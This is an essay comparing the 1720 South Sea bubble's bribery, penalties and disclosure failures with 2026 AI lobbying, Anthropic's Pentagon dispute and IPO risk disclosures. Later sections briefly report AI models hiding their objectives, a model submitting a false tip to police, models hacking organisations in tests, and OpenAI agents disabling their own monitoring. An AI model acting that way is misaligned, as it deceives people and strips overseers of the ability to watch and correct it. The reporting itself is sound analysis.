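The Commons elected the thirteen members of the Committee of Secrecy by ballot in January 1721, including Archibald Hutcheson, a critic of the South Sea scheme. In the company's cash book, the committee found supposed sales of stock with a face value of £574,500 between 4 February and 12 April 1720, with no buyers named. The company owned at most £30,000 of its own stock at the time, so it could not have delivered all the stock it claimed to have sold.

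The committee worked out the method from the directors' testimony. Robert Knight, the company's cashier, recorded a sale to a favoured person at roughly that day's price, with no payment, security or delivery date. If the price rose, Knight paid the person the difference out of the company's cash. The person lost nothing if it fell, so the company was in effect giving away options.

Someone credited with £50,000 of stock at £175 gained £500 for every £1 rise in the price. By the end of May the price had reached £550, and that person's profit was £187,500.

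| Recipient | Position | Stock (face value) | Price recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl of Sunderland | Head of the Treasury | £50,000 | about £175 |
| James Craggs the elder | Postmaster General | £30,000 | about £175 |
| Duchess of Kendal, her two nieces and the Countess of Platen | The king's mistress and others at court | £30,000 to £36,000 in total | £150 |
| Charles Stanhope | Secretary to the Treasury | £10,000 | £250 |
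| Charles Stanhope, through the Sword Blade bank | | £50,000 | £250 |

These amounts come from witnesses, and some of the recipients disputed them. Craggs denied ever asking for stock. Sir John Blunt, the director whom many members blamed for the whole scheme, had seen a note, apparently in Sunderland's handwriting, promising to pay more than £80,000. If the note was genuine, Sunderland had bought on credit, but the committee found no sign that he ever paid.

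The directors gave the most consistent account of the gifts to the ladies. James Craggs the younger, a secretary of state and the Postmaster General's son, told them that it would help the company to have shareholders of such rank. Two of the company's officers then called on the duchess, told her about the stock and asked for her support. She thanked them and wished them success.

The best-documented case was Stanhope's. The partners of the Sword Blade bank bought £50,000 of stock on credit and entered it in their own books under his name. On 11 June, when they valued the stock at £750, the profit came to £250,000, and they wrote two notes for that sum payable to Stanhope. In December, after the Commons had begun asking questions, a clerk changed the name in the books to "Stangape" on a partner's orders and destroyed the notes. Stanhope denied any involvement, and two of the partners told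 the Commons that they used his name without his knowledge.

Knight admitted that he had not thought it proper to enter the names of members of Parliament in the cash book. When the directors pressed him for a full list, he said that he would have to give up "forty or fifty of the Company's best Friends". He had also recorded loans of £800,000 and £250,000, most or all of them fictitious, to explain why the company did not have the money from the supposed sales.

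Later retellings added mistakes. Charles Mackay, in the text that Bibliomania reprints, attributes the £30,000 of stock to the younger Craggs instead of his father. He also presents £794,451 as evidence of Aislabie's profits. The committee had found that sum passing through an account of Aislabie's son-in-law, Edmund Waller, over about eight months. The same money could have gone in and out several times, so the figure measures the volume of trading and is weak evidence of profit.

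### Bribery, shared interest and honest belief

A politician could have supported the company because it had bribed him, because he owned its shares, or because he thought the scheme was good for the country.

The free stock was ordinary bribery. The recipients paid nothing, the company hid their names, and one director said much of the stock had gone to help the bill through. It was also more effective than cash, because its value depended on the bill passing and the price continuing to rise, whereas a minister who had taken cash could have turned against the company the next day. Aislabie and the younger Craggs attended a private meeting at which sixteen directors discussed selling new stock at £300, and everyone there agreed to promote the sale.

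Members who had bought shares with their own money also gained when the price rose, but they could lose money too, and they owed the company nothing. At least four of the company's directors sat in the Commons. A member might sincerely have believed in the scheme partly because he had invested in it, and his vote alone is not enough to tell whether the belief or the investment came first.

Honest supporters had some evidence for their position. In 1719 the company had carried out a smaller exchange of shares for lottery annuities, and about two-thirds of the holders had accepted. Walpole and the Bank's other friends also wanted the debt converted, but by the Bank.

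Bribery probably did not decide the final vote. If fifty of the members who voted for the bill were Knight's friends, and all of them had voted against it instead, it would still have passed by 122 to 105. The recorded gifts also do not explain why the Commons preferred the company to the Bank, because the first entries date from 4 February, two days after the House accepted the company's offer. Knight may have made promises earlier, and a few ministers could influence many votes, but the company might have won without bribing anyone.

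The free stock may have mattered more after the bill passed, when ministers had the authority to restrain the directors but a financial reason not to. Sir Joseph Jekyll, an MP who pressed for severe penalties, told the Commons in 1721 that the Treasury could have prevented the harm the directors did.

### The penalties of 1721

When Parliament met in December 1720, Walpole argued against an immediate inquiry. He and his allies said that if the City of London were on fire, wise men would put out the flames before looking for whoever had started it. To restore confidence, he proposed moving £18 million of South Sea stock, half to the Bank of England and half to the East India Company. Jekyll answered that nobody could cure a disease without first finding out what it was.

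The investigators soon lost their main witness. On Saturday 21 January 1721 the committee let Knight leave an examination to attend the House of Lords, and he fled that evening. He reached the Austrian Netherlands, where the province of Brabant refused to extradite him under an old privilege against sending accused people elsewhere for trial. British History Online reports that many suspected the real obstacle was in London. Without Knight and his green notebook of names, the committee struggled to prove who had received the stock.

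| Person | What the Commons decided |
|---|---|
| Charles Stanhope | Cleared over the £10,000 of stock, by 180 votes to 177 |
| John Aislabie | Expelled and sent to the Tower of London |
| Sir George Caswall, a Sword Blade partner | Expelled and sent to the Tower |
| Earl of Sunderland | Cleared by 233 votes to 172 |
| James Craggs the elder, who had died | His estate to lose everything gained since 1 December 1719 |

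If two members had changed sides, the House would have found against Stanhope. The acquittals are therefore weak evidence that he and Sunderland were innocent. The case against Aislabie was stronger because Francis Hawes, one of the directors, testified that Aislabie had arranged for their joint account book to be burnt and had given Hawes a discharge for a balance of about £842,000.

No existing law clearly covered what the directors had done, so Parliament wrote a new one to take their property. Thirty-three directors and officers had to declare their estates on oath, which totalled about £2.02 million. In committee, members voted to let them keep about £336,000, or one-sixth.

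Members settled each allowance separately. They left Blunt £1,000 of his £183,000, although his supporters pointed out that he had told the committee more than anyone else. Hawes kept £31 of £40,000. Sir Theodore Janssen kept £50,000 of £243,000, while Sir Jacob Jacobson, whom members thought barely involved, kept nearly everything. John Grigsby, the accountant, kept £2,000, after one member proposed that he keep "as much Gold as he could eat" because he had once told his coachman to feed gold to his horses.

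This process punished some people according to their guilt, but friendships and grudges also affected the outcome. The House voted by a margin of four votes to give Sir Lambert Blackwell £10,000 instead of £5,000, according to the record because he had many friends there. The politicians who had taken stock, or their colleagues, voted on the directors' fate, while the directors had lost most of their influence when the price collapsed.

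Historians often credit Walpole with saving the ministry from the scandal. The debates support part of this. He delayed the inquiry, asked that the elder Craggs's heirs have lawyers, and moved that Aislabie keep everything he had owned towards the end of 1719. The House rejected that motion by 18 votes and set the date at 20 October 1718 instead. Another member, Nicholas Lechmere, remarked that Walpole had already helped several others in the same position. The debates do not show how Walpole influenced the votes on Stanhope and Sunderland, and he had an honest reason to avoid a long scandal while public credit was collapsing.

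### Election money and state AI laws

American law lets companies and wealthy individuals spend openly on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. This network of political committees supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

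Much of the argument concerns state laws. Developers complain that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Their critics reply that nobody would regulate AI if Congress overrode state laws without passing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump sided with the companies that wanted fewer state rules, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

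Election money can influence policy without changing any politician's mind. Knight credited stock to people who already held power, hoping to affect how they used that power. A political committee can instead help elect someone who already agrees with its donors and can vote sincerely for what they want. Looking for an exchange of money for votes would miss this kind of influence. A better test would compare the positions of the funded candidates with those of the opponents they defeated.

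Political spending on both sides does not guarantee a good decision. In 1720 the Bank of England and the South Sea Company bid against each other to convert the government's debt, which raised the price but did not test whether the conversion was wise. Leading the Future and Public First Action do disagree on policy, since the first wants fewer AI rules and the second wants more. But AI developers or their investors fund both, so people with no stake in the industry may still struggle to be heard.

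Ordinary shareholding gives American politicians a much weaker motive than the free stock gave Sunderland. Suppose a senator has $500,000 in a Nasdaq-100 index fund, and Anthropic joins the index and makes up 4 per cent of the fund. If Anthropic's shares then fell by a quarter, the senator would lose $5,000. A senator who held $5 million of Anthropic shares directly would lose $1.25 million, which is a good reason to require politicians to report such holdings or sell them.

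### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's size did not protect it from the government in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

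President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The appeals ruling did not overturn the California one, because the two courts considered parallel designations.

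On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. CCIA, a technology trade association with an interest in protecting contractors, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

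In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing.

The dispute is strong evidence that a boom does not automatically give a company political power. It also shows how government can weaken safety even when no one lobbies it to. Hegseth wanted the same language in the department's other AI contracts, so a rival that accepted it could win work that Anthropic lost. Other developers may conclude that limits on military use are too expensive to keep.

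Anthropic's refusal is also better evidence of honest belief than its public statements, because it put government business at risk, while any company can praise safety without risking revenue. The refusal may still have helped the company commercially by reassuring customers and employees who dislike military work, so it does not prove that Anthropic acted only on principle.

### When a company asks for rules on itself

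On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Outside evaluators of models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

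A request for regulation does not by itself show regulatory capture. Anthropic could want a law because it thinks its technology is dangerous, because the law would burden smaller rivals, or because it would prevent a stricter one. Each motive would lead it to draft a bill, so the bill's contents matter more than its existence.

A rule can favour large companies even when its supporters are sincere. Suppose that testing and reporting cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, based on its third-quarter pace, but half the revenue of a developer that brings in $100 million. A company that supports such a rule but opposes an exemption for small developers is probably trying to keep rivals out. That explanation is much weaker if the company supports the exemption.

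The criticised parts of Anthropic's bill fit this explanation poorly, because the bill looks more like an attempt to get a milder law than an attempt to exclude competitors. Letting evaluators work without a licence would make testing cheaper for everyone, and the high standard for blocking a model would help any developer whose model the government wanted to stop. The largest developers would probably benefit most from that standard, since they are the most likely to build a model that alarms the government.

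The judgement also depends on what would happen otherwise. Even a limited power to block a model would be a real constraint compared with the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026, but a concession to developers compared with the main bill in Congress. Anthropic could sincerely believe that a mild law had the best chance of passing, but it also had a financial reason to reach that conclusion. Its reply about state laws may be fair, since lawyers often write early drafts too broadly. The court standard is harder to explain as careless wording, because the drafters had to decide how much the government must prove.

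Outsiders can get stronger evidence by checking whether a company asks for weaker rules in private than it supports in public, and whether it keeps supporting a rule after an amendment makes it more expensive for large developers. Once a law is in force, they can also compare how regulators treat the companies that backed it and their competitors.

Knight hid payments that would have been corrupt even if every argument for the scheme had been right. Anthropic instead circulated a proposal privately, a common way to lobby that involves no payment to legislators. But safety advocates could not answer the company's case until someone leaked the draft. If Congress required lobbyists to publish any bill text they gave its members, critics could respond before those members made up their minds.

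## What companies must tell investors

A Londoner thinking of buying South Sea stock in 1720 could easily find out its price. John Castaing's *The Course of the Exchange* listed share prices twice a week, and several newspapers printed them. Anyone could pay sixpence to spend the day at Jonathan's, the coffee-house where much of the trading took place. Parliament had set the terms of the debt conversion by law, so a careful buyer could also work out how much interest the government would pay the company.

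Investors found it much harder to learn what the company earned from trade, because the directors published no complete accounts. Novel Investor's *The First Crash*, a set of notes on Richard Dale's book about the bubble, describes how trading companies used newspapers to publish whatever they wanted shareholders to know. False reports were common. In February 1720 a rumour of disturbances in Scotland by supporters of the exiled Stuart family apparently cut the price of South Sea stock by 10 per cent in a day.

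Promoters of smaller schemes often gave even less information. Financial History quotes an advertisement in the *Daily Post* of 21 May that sought £6 million for an unnamed project "of more certain profit to the encouragers thereof" than any earlier undertaking. Most advertisers at least named a definite purpose.

### Hutcheson's calculations

Archibald Hutcheson, an MP who later sat on the Committee of Secrecy, tried to work out from public information what South Sea stock was worth. He dated the preface of his first pamphlet 31 March 1720, two days before the Commons passed the South Sea bill. In *Some calculations relating to the proposals made by the South-Sea Company*, he calculated how much new subscribers would lose at various prices and how much the old shareholders would gain.

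A later sheet, *An abstract shewing the loss to the new subscribers*, added the yearly trading profits the company would need to cover those losses. Hutcheson assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent and a total stock of £43,558,000 if holders exchanged all the debt.

A simplified version of the calculation divides the same total into about £31.5 million of new stock and £12.1 million of old stock, with £12.1 million of government debt behind the old stock. If the company issued all the new stock at £300 per £100 of face value, it would receive £94.5 million in debt and cash. Adding the old debt and subtracting the £7.6 million it had promised the government would leave it with net assets of about £99 million. That is £227 for each £100 of stock, £73 less than a subscriber would have paid.

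The shortfall over the whole stock is £31.7 million. At 4 per cent interest, the company would need to earn an extra £1.27 million a year from trade, forever, to make the stock worth £300.

| Price of new stock | Debt and cash per £100 of stock | Shortfall | Yearly trading profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | £227 | £73 | £1.3 million |
| £500 | £372 | £128 | £2.2 million |
| £1,000 | £733 | £267 | £4.6 million |

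The company had earned just over £100,000 by shipping goods to Spanish America between 1714 and 1718, and had lost money on the slave trade. War with Spain then stopped all its trade. Even to justify a share price of £300, it needed a yearly profit about sixty times what it had recently made on goods.

The table favors the company by assuming that every subscriber would pay in full, although the June subscribers had paid only a tenth. It also assumes that holders of government debt would accept stock worth no more than their debt, although the directors had offered them considerably more in May.

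In April, Hutcheson estimated that the stock was worth £221, close to the simplified figure, when the market price was above £300. His reply to the *Flying Post*, *Some seasonable considerations*, disputed the newspaper's valuation of £448. On 11 June he told the Commons that the stock was worth £200 at most, when it was trading at around £750. At the end of August he valued it at £342, when the market price was about £775. The August figure was probably higher because the company had by then sold stock at £1,000, and the buyers' money belonged to all the shareholders.

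### Why the arithmetic did not stop the rise

Many investors already knew that the price was too high, and the historian Helen Paul argues in *Archibald Hutcheson’s Reputation as an Economic Thinker* that they sold their shares to someone else. Thomas Guy, for example, sold at an average of £420, according to *Financial History*. Hutcheson pointed out that late subscribers could make money only if the price kept climbing or the company paid very large dividends.

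In August the directors promised dividends of 30 per cent of face value for the current year and 50 per cent for later years. *south sea bubble* calculates that a payment of £30 a year at 4 per cent interest is worth £750, which was close to the market price at the end of the month. Investors in 1720 knew how to do this kind of calculation, and the arithmetic was correct.

The promised 30 per cent dividend on the full £43.6 million of stock would have cost about £13 million a year, while interest from the government at 4 per cent would have brought in £1.7 million. A buyer with Hutcheson's sheet could have found this gap, but could not have ruled out that the company had other income.

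Buyers also had to choose between rival calculations. Besides Hutcheson's reply, they could read an anonymous pamphlet, *Remarks on the celebrated calculations of the value of South-Sea stock*, which went through the *Flying Post* article paragraph by paragraph and criticized it for discouraging new subscribers. Nobody outside the company had the accounts that would have settled the argument.

Historians disagree about how much credit Hutcheson deserves. Dale calls him the father of investment analysis and treats his warnings as evidence that investors behaved foolishly. Paul replies that Hutcheson opposed the scheme mainly because he had a rival plan to pay off the national debt with a 10 per cent tax on all property. Before the bill passed, he feared that the company would succeed so well that it would take over the Bank of England. His pamphlets were long and hard to follow, and in 1720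 and 1721 he published at least fifteen slightly different ones.

Paul's criticisms explain why a reader might have ignored Hutcheson, but they do not refute his valuation. Paul accepts that trading profits were unlikely to justify the highest prices and thinks this was obvious to all but the most naive investors. If so, compulsory accounts would have helped the naive investors most and done little to restrain a speculator like Hoare's Bank.

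### Why investors check less in good times

Even a sensible investor has less reason to examine a company during a boom. In *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, Povel, Singh and Winton (2007) model investors who see a company's public report for free and can pay to look more closely. A dishonest manager can falsify the report, but a closer look reveals the truth.

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to put $100 into a company with a favourable report. A sound company will return $150 and a bad one $50, and checking which it is costs $10. If only half of the companies with favourable reports are sound, an investor who never checks will break even on average, while one who checks and funds only sound companies will gain $15. If nine out of ten are sound, the investor who never checks will gain $40 and the one who checks only $35. Investors then have no financial reason to check, so a bad company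 with a false report will get its money.

Fraud therefore becomes more attractive as times improve, up to a point. When investors are optimistic enough to fund even companies with poor reports, a bad company has no need to lie. The frauds come to light in the next slump, when money runs short and people start checking again. In London, the Commons discovered Robert Knight's false entries only after the crash.

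Povel and his co-authors also found that fraud can increase when companies make more information public. Investors who trust detailed reports spend less on checking them, which makes a false report more valuable to the company that issues it. A government that requires more disclosure therefore also needs someone to verify it, and that person should have a reason to keep checking during a boom. An auditor who could be sued over false accounts has such a reason.

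Wang, Winton and Yu tested these ideas in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (2010), using American companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. They identified frauds from enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and from shareholder lawsuits. As the model predicts, companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were more optimistic about their industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme.

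Researchers can only see the frauds that someone caught, and more people look for fraud after prices fall. Wang and her co-authors used a statistical method that estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of getting caught, and their results depend on how well it separates the two. They also studied outright fraud, so their findings apply less to companies that make true but vague statements.

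### Registration in 1844

For more than a century after 1720, a British business could become a corporation only through a royal charter or a private Act of Parliament. Many companies remained unincorporated, and anyone suing one might have to name every member. In 1844, after a Commons committee had investigated fraudulent companies, Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let businesses incorporate by registering.

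Registration had two stages, which cost £5 each. Promoters first registered provisionally, giving the company's name and purpose and their own names, and filed copies of their prospectuses. They then filed the deed that set out the company's rules, and the company became a corporation. Afterwards it had to send the registrar lists of its shareholders and a yearly balance sheet, which the public could inspect for a small fee.

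After 1844 the registrar checked that a company's papers were complete but did not judge whether the business was sound, so investors had to decide that for themselves. This was the main difference from a charter. The Board of Trade, for example, had been able to hold up the naval supplies company of 1702 because it feared speculation. Registration also gave companies fewer chances to win a monopoly or bribe a minister, because the registrar had no favours to grant.

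Registration also gave investors limited protection. Parliament required a "full and fair" balance sheet but did not define one, so directors could decide what to show. Shareholders remained liable for all the company's debts until 1855. In 1856 Parliament dropped the requirement to file accounts, and did not restore it for public companies until 1907. Registration did not prevent another boom in 1845, when railway shares soared. Railway promoters had to complete only the provisional stage of registration, though they still needed a private Act to build their lines.

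American law since 1933 has followed the same principle, with much stricter rules about content. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC for confidential review, and it published the document on 26 October. The SEC can demand more information before a sale, but it does not decide whether the shares are a good investment. Anthropic had to state on the cover that no regulator had approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

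### Anthropic's warnings

Companies list the dangers to their business in a part of the prospectus called risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of Anthropic's risk factors, 69,800 words, with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum. Quantinuum does not train frontier AI models, so length alone is weak evidence that a company has been candid about catastrophic risks.

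Some of the risks Anthropic has disclosed to investors are unusual. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the company warns its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic says this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, any of which could hurt the business. It also warns that a serious accident involving another developer's model could harm Anthropic.

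Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company told investors that a model whose goals differ from its developers' could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Nolan also reports that the company admitted models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". These warnings matter to shareholders because they concern the company's ability to detect its own problems.

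Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The company also said that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, and that attackers had already used AI in major cyberattacks.

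In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook because it had described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it had already happened. A company can therefore mislead investors by presenting a known event as a possibility, even if each sentence is literally true.

Investors can't judge how serious a company's failures were from general admissions alone. ABC News reported that Philadelphia police officials said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July 2026, and that Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Investors can learn more from a dated account of such an incident, including its cause and the company's response, than from another paragraph on what might go wrong.

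Critics dispute that Anthropic was unusually frank. Mowshowitz argues that it played down the danger, mentioning human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". This wording leaves out the names of those who raised the concerns and how likely they thought extinction was.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had been much more direct in September. The State of AI, a news site, quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the decade, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what they intend.

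Hubinger was giving his own estimate, and a company need not adopt every employee's view. But anyone who read only the prospectus sentence would probably underestimate how worried the company's senior safety staff were. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor should consider that plan together with the warning about safety measures falling behind, since building better AI this way could make it more likely that they do.

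### SpaceX and OpenAI

Risk factors take up 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus and 93 of the 335 in Anthropic's. SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, so it might reasonably give AI less space. A fairer comparison would look at whether each company reported failures of its AI safeguards, their causes and any resulting limits on the use of its models.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, though by September 2026 it had hired lawyers for a listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). For now it chooses what to tell the public. It publishes reports on its models' safety tests, and in October it said that its AI agents had disabled their own monitoring. These reports can contain more technical detail about safety than a prospectus.

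OpenAI does not have to publish audited accounts or report on a fixed list of subjects. Outsiders learned only from news reports that its revenue had stalled in the autumn. American law forbids a private company to deceive the people who buy its shares, but it does not give the public a right to see the documents those buyers receive. If OpenAI lists in 2027, investors will be able to compare its safety reports with its prospectus.

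### Harm to people who own no shares

The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that a company's prospectus covers harm to other people only if it also harms shareholders. Anthropic discusses lost jobs and catastrophic accidents because they might cost it money.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document called a Public Risk Statement. He would draw its subjects from a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam from court cases, investigations and other reports. He points out that Anthropic mentions excessive reliance on AI once in its risk factors and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills among people who let AI do their work. In the new statement, the company would have to explain who checks the AI's output and whether they have the time, records and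 authority to overrule it.

His examples are a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing material. None of these cases shows harm by an Anthropic product. They are better evidence for an industry-wide reporting rule than for a special duty on one company.

Anthropic already has some disclosure obligation because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter requires it to balance profit with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti thinks its reports describe effort more than results. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the company if it neglects those people.

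Supporters of the existing system can reply that liability already makes it expensive to leave out a serious warning. Officers and directors sign the prospectus, and The State of AI argues that this turns extinction risk from a casual talking point into a formal statement. Investors who buy the shares can sue the company, its directors and its banks over an important omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If harm to outsiders could lead to lawsuits, bans or lost customers, the company has to disclose it.

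This reply works best when the company would have to pay for most of the harm. Suppose an AI product causes $10 billion of damage to the public, but courts make the developer pay only $1 billion because most victims cannot prove what caused their losses. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, $1 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of its value, and its lawyers might decide that it does not need to tell investors.

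Liability is also weak for the largest risks. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and if it failed to disclose a risk that then killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

The effect of liability also depends on the share price, because buyers can generally recover only the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offering price. Anthropic's shares closed well above that price on 3 December, so investors who bought in the offering and still held their shares had no loss to claim, whatever the company might have left out. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest while prices are rising, when Povel and his co-authors also expect investors to check least.

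Liability can also encourage companies to warn about everything, since leaving out a warning could cost them billions and adding an unnecessary one costs little. Important admissions then become harder to find. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and that possibility gives it a reason to say less outside the prospectus.

A Public Risk Statement would need some way to punish false claims, or companies could use it as advertising. Independent auditors could check a short list of facts, such as the number of serious incidents, how long the company took to fix each one and how often it released a model before finishing its safety tests. The public could compare these figures between companies and from year to year without judging how dangerous AI is. Companies might define "serious incident" narrowly, so a regulator would have to write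 the definition.

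## Whether a rush of money weakens safety

Most research on the boom of 1720 concerns share prices and the law, so the evidence on physical harm comes from a few overseas ventures. Investors funded a Scottish colony at Darien in the 1690s, the French settlement of Louisiana under John Law, and the South Sea Company's slave trade. All three were deadly, but not necessarily because of a rush of money. A venture can also kill people because its backers know too little about the conditions or do not care what happens to the people they send.

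### The Darien colony

Scotland's Parliament created the Company of Scotland in 1695 to trade with Africa, Asia and the Americas. The English Parliament saw it as a threat to the East India Company and frightened off the new company's London subscribers. In February 1696 the directors opened a subscription in Edinburgh instead, and by August about 1,400 subscribers had promised £400,000, an enormous sum for a poor country. Subscribers had to pay only a quarter at first.

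William Paterson, one of the founders of the Bank of England, persuaded the directors of the Company of Scotland to settle Darien, on the isthmus of Panama, and carry goods between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Spain claimed the land. Five ships with about 1,200 people left Scotland in July 1698 and arrived in November. Fever spread, food ran short, and English governors in the Americas forbade their colonists to supply the Scots. The survivors left in June 1699. A second expedition of about 1,300 people sailed before reliable news of the failure reached Scotland, found the settlement empty and surrendered to Spanish forces in the spring of 1700. About 2,000 people died in the two expeditions.

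Ignorance explains the first expedition's failure better than haste does. The directors spent more than two years buying ships and stores, but Paterson seems never to have visited the site, and the directors relied partly on Lionel Wafer, a surgeon who had lived there for a few months in 1681. The second expedition seems more rushed, since the news would probably have reached the directors if they had waited a few weeks. They had a financial reason not to wait, because they still needed subscribers to pay further instalments, but this does not prove that money decided the sailing date.

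The shareholders eventually recovered the capital they had paid in, with 5 per cent interest, under the treaty that united England and Scotland in 1707.

### Settlers in Louisiana

Haste is easier to see in Louisiana. The Mississippi Company's 1717 charter required it to bring 6,000 settlers and 3,000 enslaved Africans to the colony within 25 years. Between late 1717 and the spring of 1721 it sent about 7,000 Europeans, exceeding its quota of settlers in about a seventh of the time.

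Many of the new arrivals were forced to go, including more than a thousand smugglers and other exiles. Guards earned a payment for each vagrant they seized in Paris. The seizures caused riots, and in May 1720 the government stopped deporting people to Louisiana. Thousands of Germans signed up, and many died of disease around the port of Lorient while waiting for ships.

The company landed people on the Gulf coast near Biloxi, where it had too little food and too few boats to take them up the Mississippi to farm. At least half of the 7,000 had died or left by the mid-1720s.

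The company had its own officials in the colony, so ignorance is a weak excuse. Law had a reason to hurry, because investors who heard of a growing colony might pay more for shares, although most of the company's income came from taxes and interest. He may also have believed that a large colony would succeed where a small one had failed. The boom probably led the company to send too many people too fast. The crash then left it short of money and less able to feed the thousands who still depended on its supplies.

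### Deaths in the slave trade

The South Sea Company carried roughly 34,000 Africans across the Atlantic, of whom about 30,000 survived the voyage, a death rate of about 12 per cent. That figure excludes people who died before the ships left Africa or after the company sold them.

The boom of 1720 did not cause these deaths, because war had stopped the trade in 1718, before the share price rose. Helen Paul has found that the death rate on the company's ships was similar to that of other British slave traders. The company had a financial reason to keep captives alive until it sold them, but its business depended on treating them as goods. Investors who moved more slowly and examined the accounts more carefully could have financed the same trade.

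A rule that slowed investment might have saved some of the Louisiana settlers, but it would have done little for the captives unless it also banned the slave trade.

### How a race rewards haste

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a capability, *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

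A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it dislikes losing to that rival. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, that the leader is ahead by 0.4 and that *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.5. It would do so, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5, compared with 0.45 (half of 0.9) if it let the leader win. If the leader chose 0.8, the second team would expect 0.4 either way, so it would gain nothing by cutting safety to win. The leader therefore chooses 0.8, and the probability of disaster is 20 per cent.

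In general, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two. If *e* is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the average probability of disaster is about 23 per cent with two teams and 45 per cent with five.

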